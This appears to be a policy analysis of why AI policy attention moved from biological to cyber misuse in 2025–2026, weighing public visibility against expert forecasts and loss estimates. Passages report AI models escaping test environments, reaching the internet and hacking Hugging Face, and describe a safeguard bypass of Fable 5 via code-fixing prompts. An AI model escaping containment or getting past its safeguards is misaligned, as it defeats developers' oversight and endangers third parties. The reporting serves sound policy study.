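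AI companies' safety policies are easier to compare because they usually list the dangers they cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers 12 companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards or a pause.

Ten of the 12 company policies cover both cyber and biological misuse. The exceptions are the Korean company Naver, which gives biochemical weapons as its example of misuse and doesn't list cyber, and the Canadian company Cohere, which lists malware but not biology. When METR first compared such policies in August 2024, it already found thresholds for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, so companies did not add cyber to these policies by dropping biology.

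Some companies use nearly the same wording for cyber and biological misuse. Google DeepMind's first threshold in each area covers models that add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Other companies treat the two differently. Anthropic had two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for helping people with basic technical training and a higher one for helping state programmes, but only one description for cyber operations. The coding company Magic listed cyberattacks as a threat and biological weapons as "potentially" one.

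A framework can name both risks even if the company's staff spend nearly all their time on one. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, so in practice they were putting biology first at that point. METR's comparison also predates Mythos, and companies may have changed their priorities since.

By early 2026 there were signs of more detailed work on cyber. In February the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading AI companies, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Most thresholds covered AI that either enables unskilled people to carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks by itself. The companies had paid less attention to how AI could help highly skilled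 state groups, even though these groups may be able to cause the most harm.

This was the first report in the Forum's series on frameworks to deal with a single kind of risk. The Forum had already published a separate brief on thresholds for biological risk, which the cyber report links to. Someone counting only the reports in the series would have recorded one for cyber and none for biology, which would make it look as though the industry had put cyber first.

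## Episodes in which attention rose, and the rival explanations

The document counts stop before the summer of 2026, when the American shift toward cyber became clear, so the order of events is better evidence. If visibility drives attention, officials should act soon after something becomes public and do little about dangers that stay hidden. Two hard cases for this idea come from biology. The anthrax letters of 2001 were an actual attack, while in 2023 and 2024 biology led the AI agenda without an attack.

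### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Congress passed a bioterrorism preparedness law in June 2002. In July 2004 the Project BioShield Act provided $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments against biological and other unconventional weapons, and BioShield was one of several programmes.

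The anthrax letters were about as clear a focusing event as one could find. The spending that followed was out of proportion to the harm they did, but not necessarily to the danger, because officials were preparing for a much larger attack. Officials also learned from the letters that somebody had the material and was willing to use it.

The first anthrax letters were postmarked a week after the attacks of 11 September, and Congress would probably have spent more on security even without them. The United States had also been stockpiling medicines for a biological attack since 1999, and in June 2001 a group of former senior officials had simulated a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. So the letters probably accelerated an existing policy, but it is hard to say by how much.

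The FBI eventually concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. By then Congress had spent years funding defences mainly with foreign terrorists and hostile states in mind. Officials could not identify the source of the attack from its visibility alone.

### 2023 and 2024: attention without an attack

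In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House they would test their models for biological and cyber risks. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Biden's executive order followed in October, and in April 2024 the White House published its framework for screening DNA orders. In an explainer on AI and biological risk from this period, CSET noted growing concern in government directives, international conferences and headlines.

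Biology drew more attention, though the 2023 order also covered cyberattacks. Nobody had carried out a biological attack with AI's help, so something other than incidents must have persuaded officials, much of it expert warnings. Amodei's forecast, for example, rested on work with biosecurity specialists who had tested Anthropic's models, and on the assumption that the models would keep improving.

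Exercises also helped raise attention. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training spent an hour testing how much chatbots would help them obtain a pandemic pathogen, and the researchers who ran the exercise published a worried account of it in June 2023. Larger exercises had more reassuring results. RAND's planning teams did no better with a chatbot than without one, and when OpenAI tested 100 people in early 2024, it found only small gains that might have been due to chance. If officials had been responding only to these measurements, their concern should have fallen that winter.

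The memory of COVID-19 probably made the warnings easier to believe, because officials had just seen what a pandemic does to hospitals and the economy. But it can't explain the timing by itself. The pandemic began in 2020, and worry about AI took off only after capable chatbots arrived. The effect of that memory is also hard to measure. A researcher could check whether the officials who mentioned COVID-19 most often in 2023 also pushed hardest on AI and biology, but those officials might also have known more about public health.

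This episode is a serious problem for the claim that visibility explains attention. Warnings and exercises are visible too, but if a forecast in a Senate hearing counts as visible evidence, so does almost anything that reaches an official, and the claim then predicts little. A better defense of the claim is that attention based on forecasts is fragile. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, while concern about AI hacking later grew under him even though he disliked AI regulation.

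### The British institute changes its name

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the institute's original mandate.

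The UK government's official announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons first among serious risks, ahead of cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, so the change was not a move from biology to hacking. The institute gave up its work on bias and freedom of speech, and gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change".

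No famous AI-assisted attack preceded the name change. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) instead cited a clear rise over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security, and said the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Kyle's reasons had more to do with test results and political language than with incidents. The episode is good evidence that governments had come to prefer talking about security, but it doesn't help explain why cyber later overtook biology.

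### The espionage disclosure of November 2025

Anthropic published its report on the Chinese espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. Thirteen days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Amodei asking him to testify. The committee's letter summarised the report at length, including Anthropic's admission that the model sometimes made up login details.

The hearing took place on 17 December, 34 days after the disclosure. Anthropic's Logan Graham appeared alongside witnesses from Google, a quantum security company and an investment firm, according to the official notice, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025). IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that members focused on the espionage case. Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, told them that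 "if we mess this up it changes everything forever".

Not much followed. Axios reported that some members of Congress were more sceptical of fast AI development than the Trump administration, but didn't agree on what rules they wanted. The companies asked for better ways to share information about threats. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a commentary on the episodes of 2025 and 2026, calls the event a "sleepy congressional hearing" and says people had almost forgotten the case by the new year.

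The timing supports the visibility explanation, at least for Congress. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and coordinated with the authorities during its ten-day response, so some officials knew about it weeks before the public did. The committee sent its letter only after publication. The size of the response fits the explanation less well, because a real attack by a foreign government, with named methods and confirmed victims, led to only a letter and one morning of testimony.

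### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the general public because of its hacking ability. It shared the model with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Nobody had used Mythos in an attack, so the reaction to it should be counted as a response to a demonstrated ability rather than to cyber misuse.

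The reaction was still much larger than the one in November. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* cites reports that American officials began urging big financial institutions to test models like Mythos. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei that month. A draft executive order had leaked by 22 May, and Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that the order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to it. He signed it 56 days after the Mythos announcement.

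Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) says, however, that Mythos led the administration to accelerate AI policy work already under way, much as the anthrax letters sped up older plans. Fear was only part of the reaction, since the article also reports that officials had been pressing for more federal agencies to get Mythos so that those agencies could test their own networks.

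The order's text, given in full in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reflects this. It directs the Treasury to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates repairs. It makes it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools. Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it, and the order rules out reading this as a licensing requirement. The order also directs prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers, but it never mentions biology.

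Despite that omission, the government was still looking at biological risk. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and these tests also cover biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Michael Klare saw the June order and a national security memorandum issued days later as signs of a more cautious attitude to AI in general (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026).

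### Eighteen days of export controls

The government's strongest act came ten days after the order and had little to do with it. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. SecureBio says the company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

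The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

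Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. This account comes from the company under restriction, although CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

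Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, in return, Anthropic promised to find and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and tell the government when it came across malicious use. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as "a fragile truce".

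Public visibility can't explain the directive, because the Amazon report wasn't public. Officials acted on private information, as we would expect if they were responding to danger. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, the danger was small, and officials could have discovered this by running the same prompts on an older model. They may have been nervous after two months of hearing about Mythos. They may also have been motivated by a dispute with Anthropic in particular, and Hersman calls the government's handling "seemingly punitive". However, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

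Anthropic, Amazon and the government settled the dispute in under three weeks. They could all run the same test on the same code and compare the results. If someone had reported that a model gave dangerous help with a virus, checking the claim might have required another laboratory trial lasting months, or led to an argument among experts that nobody could resolve.

### Break-ins during company tests

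In late July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had broken out of a test of its hacking ability. The model, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, got past several barriers, reached the open internet and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found three similar incidents. Meta disclosed one on 6 August. By September Anthropic had found four, and Google had also confirmed break-ins.

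These were accidents rather than misuse, because nobody had asked the models to attack a real company. They raise a different policy question, whether developers can contain their own systems. Officials still responded quickly. On 3 August the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all its data about it.

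Digital Spirits asks why this event got through when earlier ones hadn't, and its list of neglected cases is probably the best evidence against a simple visibility explanation:

- In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so. This was in a 244-page technical document.
- The hacker who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence.
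- In May the security company Dragos reported that Claude, during a break-in at a Mexican water utility, had identified the systems that control physical equipment as a valuable target, although the attackers had not set out to reach them.
- On 1 July the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it thought was the first extortion operation that AI ran from start to finish.

All of this was public, and some of it did far more damage than the Hugging Face incident, but according to Digital Spirits it drew little or no reaction from the press or policymakers. Digital Spirits suggests that the difference may be due to who disclosed the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the test break-ins themselves and stressed their importance, while smaller security companies described JadePuffer and the Mexican attacks. That seems plausible, but there are other possible reasons. Most of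 the victims in the neglected cases weren't American. OpenAI's model also found and used a previously unknown flaw, which Digital Spirits acknowledges may have made the OpenAI case more serious than the others.

So an event can be easy to find, check and count without getting much attention. An event may need to be observable to get this kind of response, but someone with standing still has to tell officials that it matters.

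### September 2026 as a test

Anthropic's five biological cases became public on 10 September, after up to nine months in its private records. If visibility drives policy attention, attention to AI biological misuse should have risen after that date.

The story ran in both the conservative Washington Examiner (Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*) and the progressive news site Common Dreams (*Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026)). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded the same day that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Casar was already campaigning for a ban on superintelligent AI, so the cases may have supported his position more than they changed it.

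Experts made much the same point. The physician Céline Gounder wrote that no legal guardrails existed (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for major national security risks.

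| What became public | Was it misuse? | Early official response |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 13 November 2025 | Yes | House committee letter after 13 days, hearing after 34 |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | No, a demonstration | White House meeting the same month, executive order after 56 days |
| OpenAI's test break-in, late July 2026 | No, an accident | Letters from House subcommittee leaders and 15 state attorneys general on 3 August |
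| Five biological cases, 10 September 2026 | Possibly | A statement by one congressman the same day |

The early response to the biological cases looks weaker, but the comparison isn't quite fair because officials had probably seen the cases already. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company shared its findings with government authorities. Anthropic had also promised, when the export controls ended in June, to show the government its threat reports before publication. An agency that learned about the chikungunya platform in the summer would have had no reason to react suddenly in September. Any action it took might also be secret.

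There was other alarming AI news that week. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a senior colleague still at the company put the chance at more than 10% over ten years. Bettelheim and Owens presented the biological cases as part of this wider alarm. It is hard to tell whether the alarm drew readers to the cases or distracted from them. According to the report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Trump administration also set out in 2026 to rebuild its defences against biological weapons. This shows that it wasn't ignoring biology, but not that the five cases changed anybody's plans.

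The espionage campaign is the closest comparison because Anthropic disclosed it too. In November the House committee could name China, describe the methods and list the kinds of victims. In September Anthropic withheld the countries and institutions and didn't claim that anyone had meant harm. A committee would have had trouble saying whom a hearing was about. People could read about the cases but couldn't check much, so a muted response would count only weakly against the visibility explanation.

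Anthropic's September report could still provide a cleaner test, because it disclosed cyber and biological cases in the same document. Someone could count the hearings, letters and budget requests that cite each kind of case over the following year.

### Five rivals to visibility

The most direct rival explanation is **a real jump in cyber ability**. If it is right, attention should follow what models can do, whether or not the public knows. Mythos fits because it was well ahead of the previous trend at writing exploits, and the White House reacted within weeks. Biology had no comparable jump. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, said in August that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

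Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June that the new models followed a long-standing trend rather than a jump, and that officials shouldn't have been surprised (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. AI systems had also been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024, at first one at a time and then 15 or 20 at a time.

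If Meserole is right, the danger grew steadily while attention leapt, which favours visibility as the explanation. But the evidence for steady growth is weaker than it looks. A model that scores 93% fails on 7% of tasks, about half the 13% that the forecast implied, so "slightly above" the trend may hide a real difference. The examples are also mostly about writing software and finding flaws, while Mythos stood out at exploiting them. Steady progress can also produce a sudden danger once a model becomes good enough to finish an attack. The AI companies fund Meserole's organisation, and they have some interest in persuading Congress that nothing unexpected has happened.

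**A preference for security over safety** explains the British institute's new name and the wording of Trump's order. It predicts that bias and fairness will lose attention to crime and national security. It doesn't by itself predict whether cyber or biological misuse will get more attention, because biological weapons are as much a security threat as hacking, and Britain kept both on its agenda.

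The explanation based on **existing cyber agencies and industry** fits the American record well. The December hearing, the June hearing and the August letter to OpenAI all involved the same House subcommittee, which handles cybersecurity. Trump's order gives work to the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director. These bodies have staff who can write a letter or draft a directive the same week something happens in their field. But they also existed in 2023, when biology was prominent, so they can't explain the shift toward cyber by themselves. The loss of White House biosecurity staff in 2025 might explain it, because it left fewer people to press the case for biosecurity just before the cyber disclosures began.

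If **benefits to defenders** explained policy attention, officials would want to use the dangerous models as well as restrict them. They did between April and 2 June, when agencies asked for Mythos and the order promised AI tools to hospitals and banks. A model that finds a software flaw helps whoever repairs it, often within days. AI's benefits in biology are large, but they mostly go to medicine, and a new drug doesn't remove the weakness that a pathogen would exploit. Many of the biological safeguards also have drawbacks. Guerra wants to restrict access to the most sensitive biological data, which Owens notes could slow scientific progress. A president who wants AI to develop quickly can more easily support using AI to fix software than letting fewer scientists see data. But this explanation doesn't account for the June export controls, which took the models away from defenders as well.

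If ready remedies explain the rise in attention, they should produce quick orders with short deadlines. Five of the seven deadlines in Trump's order are 30 days, which is realistic only if agencies already know how to do the work. They have long patched software and prosecuted hackers. But biology had ready remedies too, such as DNA screening, and the administration still missed its own deadline for a new screening framework. RAND's August report lists nine measures, from controlling access to materials to detecting early signs of misuse. The availability of a remedy seems to affect how officials handle a problem they have already chosen more than which problem they choose.

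| Episode | Explanations that fit | Explanations that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Visibility; the general fear after 11 September fits about as well | Response in proportion to the harm done |
| Biology in AI policy, 2023–24 | Expert forecasts of danger, helped by COVID-19 | Visible incidents |
| British change of name, February 2025 | Preference for security language; rising test results | Visibility; a shift from biology to cyber |
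| Espionage disclosure, November 2025 | Visibility and existing cyber bodies, equally well | Benefits to defenders |
| Mythos and the June order | All except security language fit about equally well, with visibility meaning a demonstration | Visible misuse |
| Export controls, 12 June | Fear of cyber ability, perhaps exaggerated | Public visibility; benefits to defenders |
| Test break-ins, from July | Visibility, with companies that stressed the events; existing cyber bodies | Benefits to defenders; ready remedies |
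| Biological cases, September 2026 | Low observability even after publication; fewer bodies ready to respond | The idea that publicity alone is enough |

The espionage campaign was the only clear case of misuse among the recent cyber episodes, and it had the least effect on policy. The White House responded instead to a demonstration by the company that built the model. This changes the visibility claim considerably, because there could be a similar demonstration in biology.

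Mythos is also the episode where the explanations are hardest to separate, because the ability, the publicity, the benefits and the ready-made remedies all arrived together. The administration's records from before 7 April would help most in separating them. If officials were already drafting cyber rules because of classified tests, danger explains more of the rise in attention. If the March drafts were general AI policy and the cyber sections were added only after the announcement, visibility explains more of it.

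## Expert surveys and forecasts of relative danger

Cases, tests and document counts depend on what people have observed, so they cannot show whether officials were responding to danger or to visibility. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of danger that includes harm nobody has observed yet. Experts have tried to make such estimates, but few have put hacking and biological weapons on the same scale.

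### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Hung and colleagues took their ratings of economic sectors from the same survey.

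For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and "weapons & cyberattacks" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 12% chance if they took pragmatic precautions. Experts also named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns more often than any other risk.

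The study doesn't help compare cyber risks with biological ones, because it uses the MIT list of risks, which puts both in one category along with autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" also covers both. An expert who feared only hacking could have given the same answers as one who feared only pandemics.

The definition of a catastrophe makes the 21% even harder to interpret. It equates 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death, though Saeri and colleagues admit that their thresholds may not be equivalent. A few years of worse online fraud might therefore count as a catastrophe, while an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would count only if it also did enough financial or other damage.

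### Forecasts of a biological catastrophe

For the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

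The experts then gave new estimates, assuming that AI had passed various tests. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

The early result does not necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Experts who expected it after 2030 were probably imagining a far more capable AI than o3. The early result may show that the test was easier than they thought, as well as that AI was more capable.

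In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if the most advanced models were closed, companies protected their models against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in biology, so the 0.4% estimate assumes a policy that nobody has adopted.

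*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one route to an epidemic, an attack by a single person or a very small group. It starts with the number of people who could make a suitable virus, then estimates how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. In this model, future AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

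Most of the increase comes from the number of capable people rising from 89,000 to 981,000. Laboratory trials can help estimate this number, but they can't show how many capable people would try, which Righetti puts at about 0.3 per million biology PhDs a year and much lower for everyone else. Righetti based the model partly on past bioterrorism cases, so if the historical record misses most abandoned attempts, some of that omission will carry over into the danger estimate.

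Righetti's estimate of the chance of an epidemic with AI coaching is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

### Forecasts of cyber losses

Cyber harm is usually measured in money. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its own estimate, based mainly on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States, is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Of the $500 billion, individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion dealing with attacks, and $100 billion is spent on defences.

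A 20% increase caused by AI would therefore add $100 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues chose 20%, which is not a measured figure, to show how small an increase would reach the level of harm that some companies treat as severe. They argue that nobody could detect such an increase directly in the existing data, because victims underreport and definitions keep changing. People can't see how much AI adds to the total, even though individual cyberattacks are much easier to see than biological plots.

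The FBI has started to count complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The bureau says the true figure could be higher, and victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. But some scammers who used AI might have succeeded without it, so AI may have caused less than $893 million in losses.

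Much of this isn't hacking either. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Lukosiute and colleagues include fraud in cybercrime because criminals often commit it with data stolen in a hack, but this makes AI cyber misuse look more costly than it would under a strict definition.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel how much cybercrime loss people would report to the FBI in future years:

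| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The median expert forecasts a 2031 figure 52% higher with rapid progress than in the slow scenario. This difference is only part of AI's effect, because criminals would also have AI in the slow scenario.

The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This is about as close as any of the surveys comes to ranking cyber above biology. But a threshold of 50 deaths favours common kinds of harm, and the order could easily be different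 for events that kill 100,000.

### What happens when both go into one model

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to apply the same formula to cyber and biological misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracted the harm that would have happened without AI.

For cyber, the $500 billion estimate and AI agents' results on AISI's 32-step range provided starting points. Many of the other inputs still had to be assumed, and are described as illustrations. For biology, the evidence was judged too thin to support a number.

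This is a reasonable decision, but it could mislead a policymaker who sees only the results. A risk with a dollar figure is easier to put in a budget request than one marked "insufficient evidence", even if the second risk is larger. Visibility can therefore affect policy through formal risk models as well as headlines, even when no one makes a mistake.

### Two international assessments

The two main international reports of 2026 treat the difference in evidence differently. In their list of developments since 2025, Bengio and colleagues describe cyber misuse by what attackers have done with AI, and biological misuse by what testers couldn't rule out.

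Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is worse for biology, where conclusive data might come from an epidemic.

The World Internet Conference report from November distinguishes how pressing a risk is now from how severe its consequences could be. It says that the consequences of catastrophic risks could be severe but that their triggers are poorly understood. Its categories don't cleanly separate cyber from biological risks, because it classifies both cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge as misuse, but lower barriers to dangerous capabilities as catastrophic.

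The November report's advice is more useful for the comparison than its categories. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, it recommends rapid containment. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. A government that followed this advice would respond differently to hacking and pathogens, so counting its laws or press releases wouldn't show which it considered more dangerous.

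### An expected-loss comparison

With the published estimates, it is possible to make a rough comparison in dollars:

expected biological loss = extra annual chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic × value of a death

In Righetti's model, the annual chance of an epidemic rises by about 0.9 percentage points and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year, which implies about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti values these extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, or $8.3 million each.

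If AI plays a part in the same share of cyber losses worldwide as in the losses reported to the FBI (4.3%), it would play a part in about $17 billion of the $400 billion lost each year, excluding spending on defences. Without the investment scams, the figure would be about $5 billion.

The central biological estimate is therefore about six times the cyber one. The table shows how the comparison changes if the extra chance of an epidemic is ten times lower or higher, and if a death is valued at less. The Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe implies the $100,000 value, and $1 million is an invented intermediate value.

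| Extra annual chance of an epidemic | Extra expected deaths a year | $100,000 a death | $1 million a death | $8.3 million a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 points | 1,200 | $0.12 billion | $1.2 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.9 points | 12,000 | $1.2 billion | $12 billion | $100 billion |
| 9 points | 120,000 | $12 billion | $120 billion | $1 trillion |

The biological risk exceeds $17 billion in only three of the nine cases. Cyber ranks first if the chance of an epidemic is cut by a factor of ten, even at the highest value of a death, or if a death is valued at $1 million with the central probability. At $8.3 million a death, the two risks are equal if AI adds about 0.15 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, or one extra epidemic every 650 years. We could not determine from any historical record whether the true figure is above or below that.

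A value of $100,000 looks far too low for a rich country's government, so the left-hand column is hard to defend. The range of probabilities is easier to defend because it is about as wide as Righetti's own.

Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison. The $17 billion figure is for 2025, while the $100 billion figure is for future AI that meets Righetti's conditions, assuming no new safeguards. One condition is that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models on easier tasks, so this condition almost certainly didn't hold then. Nobody has published a similar trial of the late 2026 models.

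Comparing forecasts for both risks changes the order again, putting cyber harm ahead. The panel expected reported cybercrime losses to be 52% higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. If worldwide cybercrime rose by the same proportion, it would cost an extra $260 billion a year, more than Righetti's central biological estimate. With the safeguards in Williams and colleagues' study, AI would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic, equivalent to around $11 billion a year assuming the same number of deaths.

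The biological figure excludes state programmes, accidents, non-fatal illness and the economic cost of a pandemic. The cyber figure excludes stolen intellectual property, harm to national security and deaths caused by hospital computer failures. The biological omissions are probably larger, but this is a guess. Righetti also co-wrote the $500 billion cyber estimate, so the two figures are less independent than they look.

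These estimates don't show that cyber is the greater danger, so they can't by themselves justify its rise on the agenda. A change in the dangers could still explain the rise, and the few repeated measurements suggest that cyber danger has grown relative to biological danger. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and forecasters became slightly less worried about biology after seeing the Active Site results. An official who followed both could sensibly have moved some attention towards hacking while still thinking a pandemic would be worse.

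### Do experts just read the same headlines?

Experts' opinions depend partly on visibility if they learned about the risks from the news. The forecasting panel answered its questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026, starting six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some forecasters cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. The Delphi study's last round took place in November 2025, the month Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign. Showing experts each other's reasons can correct misunderstandings, but it can also reinforce the influence of a news story they have all read.

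Even so, headlines can't be the whole explanation. The biologists in Williams and colleagues' study thought better AI could make an epidemic five times as likely, although no AI-enabled epidemic had occurred. The public, which presumably gets most of its information about AI from the news, gave a 35% chance of a major AI-driven event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. This comparison is weak evidence, because experts probably read more AI news than the public does.

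Surveying the same people before and after an event would be a better check. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this with the Active Site trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 people to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

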